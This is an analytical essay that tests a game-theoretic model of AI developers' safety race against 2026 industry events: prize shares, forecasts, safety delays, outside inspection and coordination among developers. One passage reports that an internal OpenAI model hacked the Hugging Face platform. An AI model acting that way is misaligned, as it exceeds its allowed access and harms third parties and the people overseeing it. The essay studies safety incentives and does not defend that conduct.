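In their 2026 review, Han and colleagues write that existing models focus on winner-takes-all races, although several AI products may coexist. For example, open models that anyone can download might serve different customers from proprietary ones, at different prices. They also describe AI development as often "winner-takes-most", which leaves something for the runner-up.

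Amodei expects the industry's revenue to reach trillions of dollars before 2030, but he doesn't expect one company to collect it all. He told Patel that a few firms with different strengths could each keep healthy profits. Patel objected that a company that stopped training new models would lose its margins within about two months. If Patel is right, leadership is valuable but companies have to keep winning it, unlike in a race with a finish.

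Third-quarter revenue gives some support to the idea of coexistence. Although Anthropic's models had lost ground to competitors, according to Mowshowitz, the company's revenue grew by 45 per cent over the quarter, about as fast as OpenAI's.

The best argument for a single prize is that the first developer to build AI that improves AI might gain a permanent lead. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its prospectus that building such AI is the core of its business plan, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. But rivals only months behind might soon go through the same process, and nobody has yet observed either outcome.

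The earlier example of a runner-up that receives a quarter of the prize extends to any fraction f. In a short race, Always Safe then spreads when

p_r > 1 − (1 + 2f) / [(3 − 2f) × s].

The table uses s = 1.5. Its third row divides the prize as Anthropic and OpenAI divided their combined revenue in the third quarter.

| Runner-up's share of the prize | Universal safety is an equilibrium above | Safety spreads above |
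|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 37% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the short race, the dilemma arises only if a single winner takes the prize. If developers split it equally, safety spreads exactly when it is best for them. There is little evidence that a single developer would win, though current market shares are a poor guide to how companies would divide a prize that doesn't exist yet.

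### How long is the race?

Forecasts of advanced AI range from months to a decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The magazine adds that even most people who fear extreme risks from AI think these are a few years away. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz gives a little less than even odds that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and says he would be surprised if nothing close to that happened by the end of 2028. Amodei told Patel he was at least 95 per cent sure that systems he compares to a country of geniuses would arrive within ten years, and had a hunch, at about even odds, that they would arrive in one to three.

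These people are not all predicting the same event, and none of the events is necessarily the end of the race as Han and colleagues define it. In the model, a developer receives the prize as soon as it reaches supremacy, whereas Amodei thinks large revenues could come a year or two after the technology, or conceivably five. It may also be hard to tell who is ahead. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about AI models, argues in Schneider, Lambert and Sun's *ModelTalk* (2026) that nobody can measure the frontier.

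The forecasts are in years, while the model counts steps of development. The difference matters if research speeds up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. If all developers doubled their speed, the number of steps to supremacy would stay the same. But customers pay by the month, so each step would bring in half as much market income. In the model, that would have the same effect as shortening the race, so faster research could weaken the incentive for safety.

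Outsiders can't check how large the acceleration is. According to Mother Jones, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence from their report, saying it could help competitors.

### How much time does safety cost?

Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press story on WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

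The effect on the race may be much smaller than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones, and Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence.

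We can turn these estimates into a rough speed advantage by dividing the time a developer needs with the measure by the time it needs without it.

| Measure | Estimated delay | s if the race would otherwise take one year | s if three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 14-day wait for each model | 37 days | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| 60-day wait for each model | 126 days | 1.35 | 1.12 |

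These estimates are at best lower limits, because a developer would gain more by skipping every precaution than by skipping any one of them. They also come from a forecasting model, not observation. Lifland's own figures for the 14-day wait are somewhat lower, at about two to four weeks depending on the milestone. But if the winner takes everything, the dilemma remains even when the speed advantage is very small.

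People outside Anthropic also cannot compare the delay with what would have happened otherwise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one.

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Holding back a finished product loses sales but needn't slow research, so it resembles the model's cost of precautions more than its speed advantage. The two are hard to separate in practice, though. Amodei has said that Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

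In the model, cutting corners on safety is also the only way to go faster. Real developers can buy more computing power, but this carries a financial risk. Amodei told Patel that a company that bought enough computing power for tenfold annual growth could go bankrupt if the growth came just one year late.

### Do customers punish unsafe work?

The model assumes that customers refuse a product when they detect unsafe work, and an incident in July 2026 allows a crude check of this assumption. An internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as Mowshowitz mentions in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). According to Schneider and colleagues, the incident did much to turn AI safety into a popular political issue. Yet OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in that quarter.

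OpenAI clearly didn't lose a round's income, although new models and price cuts may have hidden some lost sales. The chance that the public learns of unsafe work could therefore be high while the detection probability, as the model defines it, is close to zero, though one incident is weak evidence for this.

Incidents like this one are even weaker evidence about the setback risk, because they didn't wipe out the developer's gains. In its prospectus, Anthropic mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admits that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors still put $81 billion into the offering. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", while Lifland believes that this would take many years of slower development. The absence of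 a disaster so far can't settle their disagreement, because even a race with a high overall risk can begin with a long period without one.

Outside inspection depends largely on the developers' consent. Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz says that companies have kept such promises only in part, because they want to protect their intellectual property. The model leaves out the incentive to refuse inspection. Every unsafe developer in it runs the same risk of detection, but a real one can lower its risk by keeping inspectors away, and a company that lets them in may look worse than a less careful rival.

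### Who is in the race?

Patel speaks of three leading firms, and several Chinese developers are close behind, many of which release their models for anyone to download. In a winner-takes-all race, the more developers there are, the higher the setback risk must be before safety spreads. With a speed advantage of 1.1, the risk must exceed 0.70 with two developers, 0.83 with three and 0.92 with five.

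But the Chinese companies depend on American ones in a way the race model leaves out. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. For instance, they train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that others have already shown to work. If American companies held new models back for six more months, the Chinese companies would be learning from models six months older. In the race model, a developer's speed depends only on its own choice, so a safe developer always loses ground to an unsafe one, but a leader would lose less ground if its followers depended on it.

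The size of the lead matters too. A 60-day wait is estimated to cause a 126-day delay, which is shorter than a six-month lead over Chinese developers but longer than a two-month lead over another American company. An American rule that applied to all domestic developers could therefore remove the more immediate threat to a careful developer. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down on its own without losing its lead. But Lifland thinks a slowdown long enough to make the risk very small would require an agreement with China.

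### Do developers slow down only together?

Statements by people inside the industry fit the short-race account well. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for slowing the automation of AI research. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Fist and Khan note in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter.

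Anthropic's commitments moved in the same direction. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that critics cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as saying that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. This policy resembles the signatory's strategy in the pledge model, which is to work safely only if its rival has signed too. A company that didn't want to slow down would also say the same thing. Tech Trenches described an earlier conditional promise by Anthropic as one the company would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse.

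Developers could face legal risk just for trying to agree to slow down. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the public support of the companies' leaders for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press. In the pledge model, commitments work much less well if a willing developer bears a cost even when its rival refuses, and legal risk that begins with a public offer to slow down is such a cost.

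The actual delays fit the short-race account less well. Anthropic postponed its training run and adopted the 14-day wait without any agreement, and OpenAI shelved a model while trying to catch up with Anthropic. In a race where the slightest lead wins everything, an Always Unsafe developer would have done neither. Investors don't seem to have feared that Anthropic would lose the race, since its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, so Tech Trenches cautions against crediting the whole rise to the delay.

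Several settings of the model could produce the same delays. The companies might believe that the setback risk is high, that a few days hardly matter, or that the runner-up will do well. They might also have goals that the payoffs leave out. Anthropic's founders control a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, so they can accept a lower profit than shareholders would like.

To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to observe how companies change their safety practices after a rival succeeds or suffers a disaster, in many races with different prizes and lengths. The public record covers only a few companies in one unfinished race, while prices, computing power and regulation are all changing.
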